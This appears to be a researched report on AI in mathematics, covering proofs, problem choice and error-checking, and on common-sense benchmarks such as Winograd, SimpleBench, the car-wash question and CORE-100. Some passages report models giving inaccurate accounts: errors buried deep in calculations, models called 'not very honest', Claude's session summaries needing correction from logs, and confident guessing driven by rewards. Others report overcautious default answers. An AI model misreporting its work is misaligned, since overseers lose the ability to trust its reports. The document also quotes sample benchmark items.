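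De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. They accept that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. By their definition, Alpöge's code isn't yet a proof, but it could become one, unchanged, once enough people understood it. The definition is about what mathematicians value, so it can't establish what the machine is unable to do.

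*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture at this summer's International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao asked mathematicians to give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. The last stage of digestion is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

### Choosing which questions matter

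In his October lecture at Caltech, "Math 2.0", Tao applied a similar argument to the choice of problems. He said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone would now harm mathematics, and warned that people may not explore other approaches if automated tools reach an open problem too quickly. Masullo's approach to the Riemann hypothesis may become an example, because he and others probably have less reason to repair his draft now that the theorem has a proof.

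Daniel Litt is more optimistic. In an essay that Howlett summarises, he imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians could add nothing to it, but Litt thinks they would "immediately get to work", because their job is to understand mathematics and they can do that by reading proofs. This is a good argument that mathematicians would still have something to do, but not that anyone would pay them to do it. The library would also contain a proof that 1,000,003 is prime and endless others like it, so readers would have to choose which proofs were worth reading. If AI could make that choice well too, people might still enjoy the library but would contribute much less.

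Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, tried to automate part of this choice. They found that simply asking a language model for a new conjecture tends to produce reworded famous problems, natural extensions of existing theory, or grand claims with little behind them. Their system instead starts from an area of mathematics where there is already some evidence of a pattern. It drafts conjectures, scores them for depth, novelty and potential significance, and translates them into Lean. All 20 candidates in their experiment passed three Lean checks:

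- Lean could read the statement.
- A search of the library, using a tactic called `exact?`, didn't immediately prove it.
- An automatic prover called `aesop` didn't prove it either.

A conjecture can pass these checks without being interesting, or even true. In the 18th century Christian Goldbach conjectured that every odd number greater than 1 that isn't prime is a prime plus twice a square. For example, 9 is 7 + 2 × 1². The conjecture fails at 5,777, but it would very likely pass all three checks, because Lean can read it and no tactic can prove a false statement. Wong and colleagues describe the last two checks as probes rather than final judgments. The result of 20 out of 20 therefore shows that the system can write well-formed statements that aren't trivial, which is much easier than coming up with a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis.

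The famous AI results of 2026 are weak evidence about whether AI can choose important problems, because people had already decided that those problems were important. In May, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, called the choice of problems "more a judgement call" and expected people to keep making it for a while (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). It is hard to train a model to make this choice because mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a question was worth asking, whereas Lean can check even a very long proof in hours or days. The weakness could therefore come from a lack of training, and nobody has shown that it is permanent. There may also be no single correct choice to learn, because mathematicians disagree about what they want to understand.

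### New theories and original ideas

Definitions are hard to judge for similar reasons. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime, because then 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 would all be prime factorisations of 6, and factorisation into primes would no longer be unique. Lean would accept either definition. Mathematicians prefer the usual one because it makes later theorems simpler, and they could only learn that by developing the theory.

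The Algorithmic Bridge argues that AI is very good at using existing mathematics but wouldn't know how to create a new branch, as Newton did when he invented calculus to study motion. On this view, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis by using an enormous amount of existing mathematics, without inventing a new kind. Jay's report that much of the code rebuilds established theory seems to fit this view. But Tao, whom Williams quotes, predicted in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. The proof may well have made such a connection, since it links prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that Root.cz calls surprising. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will help elsewhere.

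A useful theory should let people prove other things. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to some Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of the zeta function in larger number systems, such as the one obtained by adding √2 to the fractions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and reviewers still have to confirm that the code states them correctly. If the extension holds up, Axiom will have reused the method impressively quickly. But Axiom builds AI provers, so its work doesn't show that mathematicians in general can use the ideas yet.

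There are also clearer examples of originality. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. Erdős posed the problem in 1966. It concerns "primitive" sets of whole numbers, in which no number divides another, such as the primes or the set of 6, 10 and 15. Castelvecchi reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT's solution kept the original wording, yet Tao says it implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the solution to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

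This is good evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat known strategies, because the solution surprised the people who knew those strategies best. The solution may not have been typical, since Castelvecchi adds that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Jonathan Keating described a case in between, telling Hindustan Times that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combined familiar ideas that people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

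*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that Alpöge and Claude's proof could be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by Google's program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. The comparison works for originality in solving problems but not for deciding which problems are worth solving, since AlphaGo had no part in deciding that Go was worth playing.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini to write and improve programs, has come closer to finding a new question. In October 2025 five mathematicians were studying the network formed by all possible orders of a deck of cards, with arrows for swaps of two cards. They wanted two orders with an especially complicated set of other orders between them. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines to construct such pairs. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the program shrank to about five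 lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the group studied these cases, they found that the orders formed enormous hypercubes, which are cubes in more than three dimensions, though nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for them. Quanta Magazine quotes Geordie Williamson, another of the five, as saying that the structure had been there "for 50 years in front of our nose". It was people, however, who recognised what was interesting about AlphaEvolve's examples.

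These examples make it hard to argue that AI can't have any original ideas. Litt points out that nobody knows what makes people good at mathematics, so it is unclear whether they have some special ability that machines lack.

### Noticing mistakes

How often AI gives a wrong proof depends on which proofs one counts. In First Proof's October round, three of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs failed. With so few proofs, its true error rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

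The known error rate for OpenAI's October manuscripts is much lower, at about 0.4%. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 a day after releasing them, because a sign error in one also affected two that depended on it. However, OpenAI had chosen which results to publish. The Indian Express reports that only 300 of the remaining 719 main results had Lean proofs when it looked at the repository, so 0.4% is best read as a minimum.

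A system that could detect its incorrect proofs would withhold them. Anthropic's Siege withheld half of its October answers, but two of the five proofs it submitted still failed. Five proofs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that Siege could reliably identify its correct proofs.

Some of the mistakes are also hard for people to find. Howlett reported in March that, besides misusing citations, models would make a crucial error deep in a tedious calculation. Litt complained that, unlike students, the models were "not very honest". Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto feed each proof back to ChatGPT until it finds no more errors. This helps, but Castelvecchi warns that language models still miss many errors and report some that don't exist. Repeated checks by the same model also tend to leave the errors it is worst at spotting.

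People can do the checking instead. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old problem about a method for finding the lowest point of a function. ChatGPT repeatedly produced wrong proofs, but Ryu picked out the correct steps and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

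AI systems can also use better tests. Anthropic describes a 54-hour session in which Claude coordinated subagents working on the zeta function. The subagents' instructions usually included a control case, a related function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that also "proves" the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake. A careful mathematician would test an idea the same way, but Claude's own summaries of the session contained errors that Anthropic had to correct from the logs.

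The usual training rewards may explain part of the models' poor self-judgement. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, a confident guess can raise its score but never lower it, while admitting that it is stuck earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers, like the one in First Proof's October scoring, would change that incentive. Poor self-judgement may therefore be more a result of training than a missing ability. Lean can also already check proofs in the areas of mathematics that Mathlib covers well.

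## How is common sense tested, and have machines passed the tests?

Researchers test common sense by asking machines questions that ordinary people find easy and counting the right answers, because no program can check everyday reasoning the way Lean checks a proof. Machines have caught up with people on most well-known written tests, but researchers disagree about how much that proves. An older way to give a machine common sense was to write it down directly.

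### Cyc

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write everyday knowledge as logical statements that a program could reason with. He wanted to record facts that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

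Early on, Lenat estimated Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 years of work. It grew to roughly 25 million rules and facts, a hundred times his estimate, and took more than 1,000 years of work. Cyc found some government and commercial customers, but it never became the general system for reading and reasoning he had planned.

Rules that look obvious fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. In a well-known example, Cyc was processing a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It had a rule that people contain no electrical parts, and it treated the razor as part of Fred, so it asked whether he was still a person while he shaved. Adding a rule that the things people hold aren't parts of them would fix this, but the original rule is also wrong about anyone with a pacemaker. Cyc's staff could patch such cases as they came up, but nobody could list them all in advance.

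### The Winograd schema

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

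Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern made the case for the test more fully in 2012. They thought its design would prevent a machine from passing with simple statistics. The two sentences in each pair differ by only a word or two, so a rule like "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both and gets only one right. They also ruled out pairs in which the changed word tends to appear near one of the nouns, such as a pair about a fast racecar overtaking a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Without such clues, a machine would seem to need knowledge of trophies and suitcases. Guessing would score 50%, while people would score close to 100%.

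For several years machines did little better than guessing. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best of six systems in a 2016 competition got 58% on 60 similar pronoun questions. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only what the published examples needed, and they did no better than chance on new questions.

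Later hand-built systems had a problem much like Cyc's. In 2019 Arpit Sharma wrote a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background knowledge. It solved fewer than half when another program did the translating.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the standard common-sense test of 273 sentences in 2019. By November of that year, a model with extra training on similar questions had reached 90.1%. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without any such training, so practice on this type of question can't fully explain the high scores.

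Some of the sentences had shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. "Repaired" goes with roofs far more often than with trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences in the set of 273, or 13.6%. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so these shortcuts alone can't explain a score of 90%.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave further reasons for doubt in an analysis that Kocijan and colleagues discuss. Training data from the web may have included some of the test's content, and the marking was lenient. For example, marking each sentence separately gives a model credit for answering only one sentence of a pair correctly. A model that gets 10% of the sentences wrong, with each error in a different pair, solves only 80% of the pairs. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for such problems,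 the models' scores fell significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that their test was easy to mark but not an adequate measure of common sense. They said they had been wrong to assume that, because people seem to use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would need it too. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

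The 2022 argument that language models lacked common sense relied mostly on evidence from outside the test. The models still gave nonsensical answers to other everyday questions, and those that resolved a pronoun correctly often couldn't pick out the correct explanation. The argument was reasonable at the time, but it needs retesting on models that write out a chain of thought before they answer.

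### HellaSwag and WinoGrande

Researchers next tried to remove the easy questions automatically. Each question in HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues released in 2019, describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four continuations. In one question, a woman with a bucket is chasing a dog that doesn't want a bath. Most people choose the ending in which she gets the dog wet and it runs off again, rather than one in which she climbs into a bathtub with it.

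The HellaSwag test asks which of several endings best continues a short passage. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a second model tried to distinguish them from the real one. The researchers repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that the second model identified with ones it classified as real. People scored about 95% on the finished test, and the best model at the time scored less than 50%. In 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4.

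WinoGrande filtered a set of about 44,000 Winograd schema sentences written by paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. The researchers used a language model called RoBERTa to convert each sentence into numbers, and trained many simple classifiers to guess the answers from those numbers alone. If more than 75% of the classifiers got a sentence right, it probably contained a giveaway, and the procedure could discard it. After many rounds, 12,282 sentences remained.

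The filter also damaged the test by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, more than half of the remaining sentences had lost their partner. Without the partner, a program can reliably use a clue such as word order to find the answer. The filter also missed some obvious associations. One item says that a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, then asks which of them had terrible nerves.

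Language models started at about 79% on WinoGrande and had reached about 91% by 2021, compared with 94% for people. One likely reason for the rise is that each filter removes only the questions that particular models find easy. A better model may score higher by finding patterns those models missed or by understanding the scene, and its score alone doesn't show which. WinoGrande also came with thousands of training examples, from which a model could learn the question writers' habits.

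### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, a more recent test, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on space and time, social situations, and misleading wording. All but a published sample are kept private. In one published question, Beth puts four ice cubes into a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute while an egg fries in the pan. Test-takers must work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

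The arithmetic gives 20 cubes in total, 11 of them in the third minute, and the options include both numbers. The correct answer is zero because ice melts in a hot frying pan. As in the car-wash question, the answer depends on a hidden constraint.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a model's score is its average over five runs on 213 questions. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. The instructions describe the model as an expert who will "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a small hint to look beyond the arithmetic.

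| Date | Model or group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| By June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% (unconfirmed) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% (unconfirmed) |
| — | Nine people | 83.7% |

GPT-4o did no better than random guessing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, well below chance, which suggests that the tempting wrong answers worked as intended. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, more than doubled GPT-4o's score. Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in June 2026.

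The September scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a company that makes an AI browser. It describes a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September and marks the figures as unverified. In mid-November, the introduction on SimpleBench's website still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and said that people outperformed every model tested. This is only weak evidence against the 86.6% score, because the introduction has been out of date before. In November 2025 it still cited o1-preview's 41.7%, while the leaderboard on the same page had Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%. The 86.6% score is therefore plausible, but 81.9% is the latest score that the benchmark's website confirms.

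### What nine people can establish

Whether a model has overtaken people depends on a human average from nine participants. Tabbit says that each of them answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers, about 188 of them correct. If those answers were independent, the standard error of the average would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the true average for people like these would be between about 79% and 89%.

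This range is too narrow because answers from the same person aren't independent. Someone who reads carefully will do well on most of the 25 questions. Suppose people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is only a guess. The luck of which 25 questions a person gets adds about 7.4 points of variation, so the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 7.4²) ≈ 12.4 points per person. The standard error for the average of nine people is 12.4/√9, or about 4.1 points. With so few people, the 95% range extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from roughly 74% to 93%.

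Claude Fable's 81.9% and Fable 5.1's reported 86.6% both fall inside even the narrower range, so this sample of nine people is too small to show whether either model is better or worse than the average person. Fable 5.1's reported lead of 2.9 points over the human average is about six questions. But the sample was easily large enough to show in 2024 that o1-preview was far behind.

The choice of participants also matters, because all nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and other adults might do worse. But Philip claimed in 2024, in an early version of the benchmark's website (*Simple Bench*), that English speakers could score 90% or more. If he was right, Fable 5.1 is still behind. Testing a few hundred people, each with a fresh set of questions, would largely settle the matter at little cost.

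### Shortcuts and human baselines

Critics of language models say that machines repeatedly pass tests that seem to require common sense, then fail on something just as easy. They infer that the machines passed by using shortcuts. Defenders reply that critics change the standard after every success and overestimate how well people do.

Both complaints have some merit. The Winograd and WinoGrande questions do have flaws, and the designers of the Winograd challenge documented many of them. But if someone treats every passed test as a bad test, no result can prove them wrong. Kocijan and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2022 by saying what would be more convincing, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots now do both routinely, so the argument should be about how well they do them, which is harder to mark than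 a question with two possible answers.

An experiment on reading supports the complaint about human baselines. In 2024 Vittoria Dentella, Gary Marcus and others reported that models did worse than people at understanding supposedly simple statements. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues repeated the test with 120 people in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025). The half who could look back at the statement while answering got 85.2% right, and the half who could not got 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's o1 scored 100%.

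Goldberg and colleagues consider it more natural to read without looking back, and conclude that the original study overestimated human performance. But a language model has the whole text available while it answers, so it is arguably fairer to compare it with people who can reread. Those people still outperform GPT-4, but not o1.

Their criticism of the marking is more convincing. One item says that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and asks whether anyone kissed Mary. The required answer was "no", although a reader with common sense might assume that somebody kissed her back. Four in ten items used verbs of this kind, and people and the weaker models gave more "wrong" answers on them. Goldberg and colleagues re-marked the models' longer answers and judged the original scoring ungenerous or mistaken for a quarter of them. *Open Mind* published the final version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle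 statements* (2026), under a title that now ends "as well or better than humans".

In one study, people scored 86.5% on the standard set of 273 Winograd schema sentences. In another, they scored 92.1% on 143 of them. The 2019 model's 90.1% falls between the two. Kocijan and colleagues call the lower figure anomalous and note that its source doesn't describe the method, so the higher figure is the better estimate of human performance.

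An average also doesn't show whether people misunderstood a question or just slipped. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 25 language models on everyday knowledge. To tell misunderstandings from slips, the researchers gave 49 people a second try, later in the session, at every question they had got wrong, and then asked them to justify their answer. On a two-option question, someone guessing would switch to the right answer about half the time, while someone with a settled misunderstanding would usually repeat the wrong one.

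### Tests with pictures and repeated questions

On some newer tests, people outscore models by more than uncertainty about human baselines can explain. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car will fit between parked ones. People scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The designers attributed 94% of the models' errors to missed visual details and 5% to faulty logic, so the test may measure machine vision more than common sense.

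*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 prompts, some with pictures, come in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a person who got 95% of such questions right would get all four right about 81% of the time, so a fair comparison has to score people by the same rule.

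As with HellaSwag, the choice of questions affects the results. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These questions help find weaknesses, but they will make those models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions in general.

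## Where do current systems still lack common sense?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about someone who wants to get their car cleaned at a car wash 50 metres from home. Should they walk there or drive? All four chatbots shown in the original post recommended walking. A system can make such a mistake because it lacks the fact that a car wash cleans the car on site, or because it has the fact but doesn't use it. When a question comes with a picture, the system may also fail to recognize what the picture shows. All three failures can produce the same wrong answer, so a score alone rarely shows which one occurred.

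### The car wash question

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a test by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Opper asked 53 models to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 wrongly chose walking. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 were wrong every time.

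Some of the right answers rested on reasons that had nothing to do with washing the car. Perplexity's model Sonar first chose driving because walking burns calories, and growing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, mentioned that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash but still chose walking, which looks like a clear case of unused knowledge.

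Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% correctly chose driving. Many of the others probably didn't read the question carefully, because it is hard to believe that more than a quarter of adults don't know how a car wash works.

Newer models do better, but not reliably. Opper's *I want to wash my car* records a session from mid-2026 in which Claude Opus 4.8 and two of the three other models recommended walking. Opper reports two other sessions. In one, Opus 4.8 chose driving and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose walking. In the other, both models and five others chose driving. Three sessions are too few to estimate how often these models fail, but they show that some models still made the mistake after it was publicized.

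It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 still make this mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra uses context to fill routine gaps in instructions, which is the skill in question, but this is the company's description of its own product, not a test result.

### How distance outweighs the purpose

Researchers can measure whether a language model favours "walk" or "drive" by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two words, without asking it to write anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for seven open-weight models in *The Model Says Walk*. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

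Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by odds of about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, the odds were about 130 to 1. The purpose of the trip therefore cut the odds by a factor of about 33, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It began to favour driving only at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

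Five of the other models behaved similarly, switching to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Li and colleagues also tried a petrol station and a tyre shop. Across all three errands, these six models favoured the right answer on only 9 of 108 prompts.

The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving on 16 of 18 prompts. But it had only a weak preference for walking even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away, with odds of about 2.5 to 1, so a small effect from the purpose of the trip was enough to change its answer. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre at a shop 10 metres away, it slightly favoured walking. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right about the car wash because of this weak starting preference, and that its reasoning was no different in kind than the other models'.

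Their standard for real reasoning is rather strict. They expect a model that applies the constraint that the car must be at the car wash to be equally sure about driving at any distance, but a sensible person could be surer about a car wash 100 kilometres away than about one across the road. Six models switched from the wrong answer to the right one as the distance grew, which is more damaging because the car has to be there at every distance.

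The measurements also exclude any reasoning a model might do in a chain of thought, which can improve or worsen its answers. When GPT-OSS-120B had to write out a reason in Opper's test, it chose driving only once in ten tries.

### Which constraints models miss

The car wash is one example of a hidden constraint, and models handle most other kinds much better. Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and gave each one to 14 models ten times. The table gives the average score on the 142 basic questions in which a constraint applied.

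| Kind of constraint | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A flat tyre rules out driving | 93.3% |

On presence constraints, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. In 19 scenarios that came in several versions, the average score was 70.0% when the misleading detail was strong (a car wash "literally 50 meters" away) and 84.3% when it was weak (two miles away). If the models failed just because they didn't know that a car wash needs a car, their scores should have depended less on the distance.

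Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found the same weakness with different questions. BrainBench has 20 categories of five questions each, and Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

Models averaged 40% on each of the two hardest categories. The first consists of questions like the car wash one. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. The other category covers what someone could see from a particular position. Models did best on questions about exponential growth, at 95%, perhaps because puzzles about lily pads that double every day are common in their training text.

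GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which date from 2024, got every question in the car wash category wrong. The other six models averaged about 53%. The category scores are also noisy. Tang says that each model answered every question ten times, but the total of 300 responses per model implies three times. Each model's score in a category would then be based on 15 responses. For example, extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics by 26.7 points, which is four responses out of 15.

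Tang describes the questions as trivial for any adult but gives no formal human score. Three of the 100 questions were never answered correctly by any model, and without human answers it is hard to rule out that those three are bad questions.

### The same question without the constraint

Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need to bring the car. A model that recommends driving there too may not be accounting for whether the car is needed. It may default to driving as the safe choice, which would also produce the right answer to the original question.

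Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions. A hidden constraint applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. One pair differs only in whether the object to move is a couch or a lamp. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% on the versions with the constraint, 0% on those without it, and 0% on pairs, because it would never get both versions right.

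A scenario could enter the set only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. In July 2026 the researchers asked ten models each question seven times, with two options to choose from. The pairs column counts the scenarios in which a model's most frequent answer was right in both versions.

| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Pairs right, out of 100 | Presence constraints |
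|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 82 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 81 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% | 80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 71 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 66 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 75% | 64 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 63 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 41 | 28% |
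| Human raters | 96% | 90% | — | — |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly when the constraint applied, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. But in 19 of the 100 pairs it also gave the cautious answer when there was no constraint, so it ranked fourth when scored on pairs. Every model made this mistake more often than it missed a real constraint.

Being too cautious is usually the less serious mistake. Someone who drives to collect a lamp wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car. A user might therefore reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 to a model with a better pair score. The pairs are useful for checking whether a model's answer depended on the constraint or was merely the safer option.

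The last column covers 16 scenarios like the car wash, in the version with the constraint. GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes, so the results are more mixed than Li and colleagues suggest when they say that the leading models haven't solved this problem. Some of the success may come from training on discussions of the viral question. But the ten models together chose driving only 46% of the time when the errand was to have new tyres fitted across the street, so whatever they learned from the car wash didn't carry over well.

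The human score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the scenarios using the same ratings that produced the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is close enough to the human score that neither is clearly better. The newest model in the table is several months older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody seems to have published paired results for those two models.

### Do models know what they fail to use?

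Most of these failures probably come from models not using knowledge they have. CORE-100 included an extra version of each scenario that stated the requirement without giving the answer, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant remark of the same length. These models could evidently reason from the requirement once it was stated.

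Models sometimes work out the right answer and still give the wrong one. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks recorded a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its chain of thought, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk".

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the unused knowledge inside two open-weight models. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the numbers each model computes while processing a prompt. The probe correctly identified whether a prompt contained the hidden constraint 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

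The researchers then copied the model's internal numbers from a run where the prompt stated the constraint into a run where it didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by almost 600. In GPT-OSS-20B it made almost no difference, even though the probe had worked on that model too. They concluded that both models represent the constraint but don't reliably use it when choosing an answer.

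This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Its scenarios came from the earlier 500-prompt collection, where the two versions of a question often differ in much more than the constraint, so the probe may have detected other differences in wording. The copied numbers came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the experiment may have given Qwen3-14B new information rather than letting it use something it had already computed.

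The paper also reports that asking models to think step by step, or to list what the goal requires, made them far too cautious when no constraint applied. A language model graded these answers, and such graders can be badly wrong. In a check for *The Model Says Walk*, a grader that had been told about the constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. When a simple program scored the answers instead, most of the same prompts changed the results by only a few points in either direction. The August paper reports an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6, so its results on longer thinking deserve little weight.

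More careful prompting does not easily fix the problem. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that Li and colleagues had planned to test on CORE-100, only one clearly improved the score, by about four points. Tang likewise found that extended thinking added only about three points overall.

### Clocks, videos and housework

When models fail on tasks involving pictures, the cause is more likely to be perception than a lack of common sense. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models' training data certainly includes explanations of how clocks work. If someone describes the short hand as halfway between 3 and 4 and the long hand as pointing at 6, a current chatbot should have no trouble answering 3:30. From a picture, it first has to find the hands,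 tell them apart and judge their angles. A small error in the short hand's angle can turn 3:30 into 4:30.

The AI Index came out months before GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the newest models still fail at reading clocks. But Astra scored far below people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which attributes the gap mostly to missed visual details.

Predicting what objects will do in a video tests physical knowledge more directly. In IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, a model watches clips of a simulated world and has to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object disappearing while hidden behind another. People were almost perfect, while most models did little better than guessing. This was striking because babies seem to expect hidden objects to keep existing. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and a model that loses track of an object between frames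 would fail even if it had learned that objects don't vanish.

Household robots scored even lower in the AI Index, completing only 12% of their tasks. This is good evidence that robots can't yet do most housework, but poor evidence that the cause is a lack of common sense about kitchens and laundry. Housework has many steps, and a single slip can spoil the result. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20). It might understand exactly what to do and still fail because it dropped a plate.

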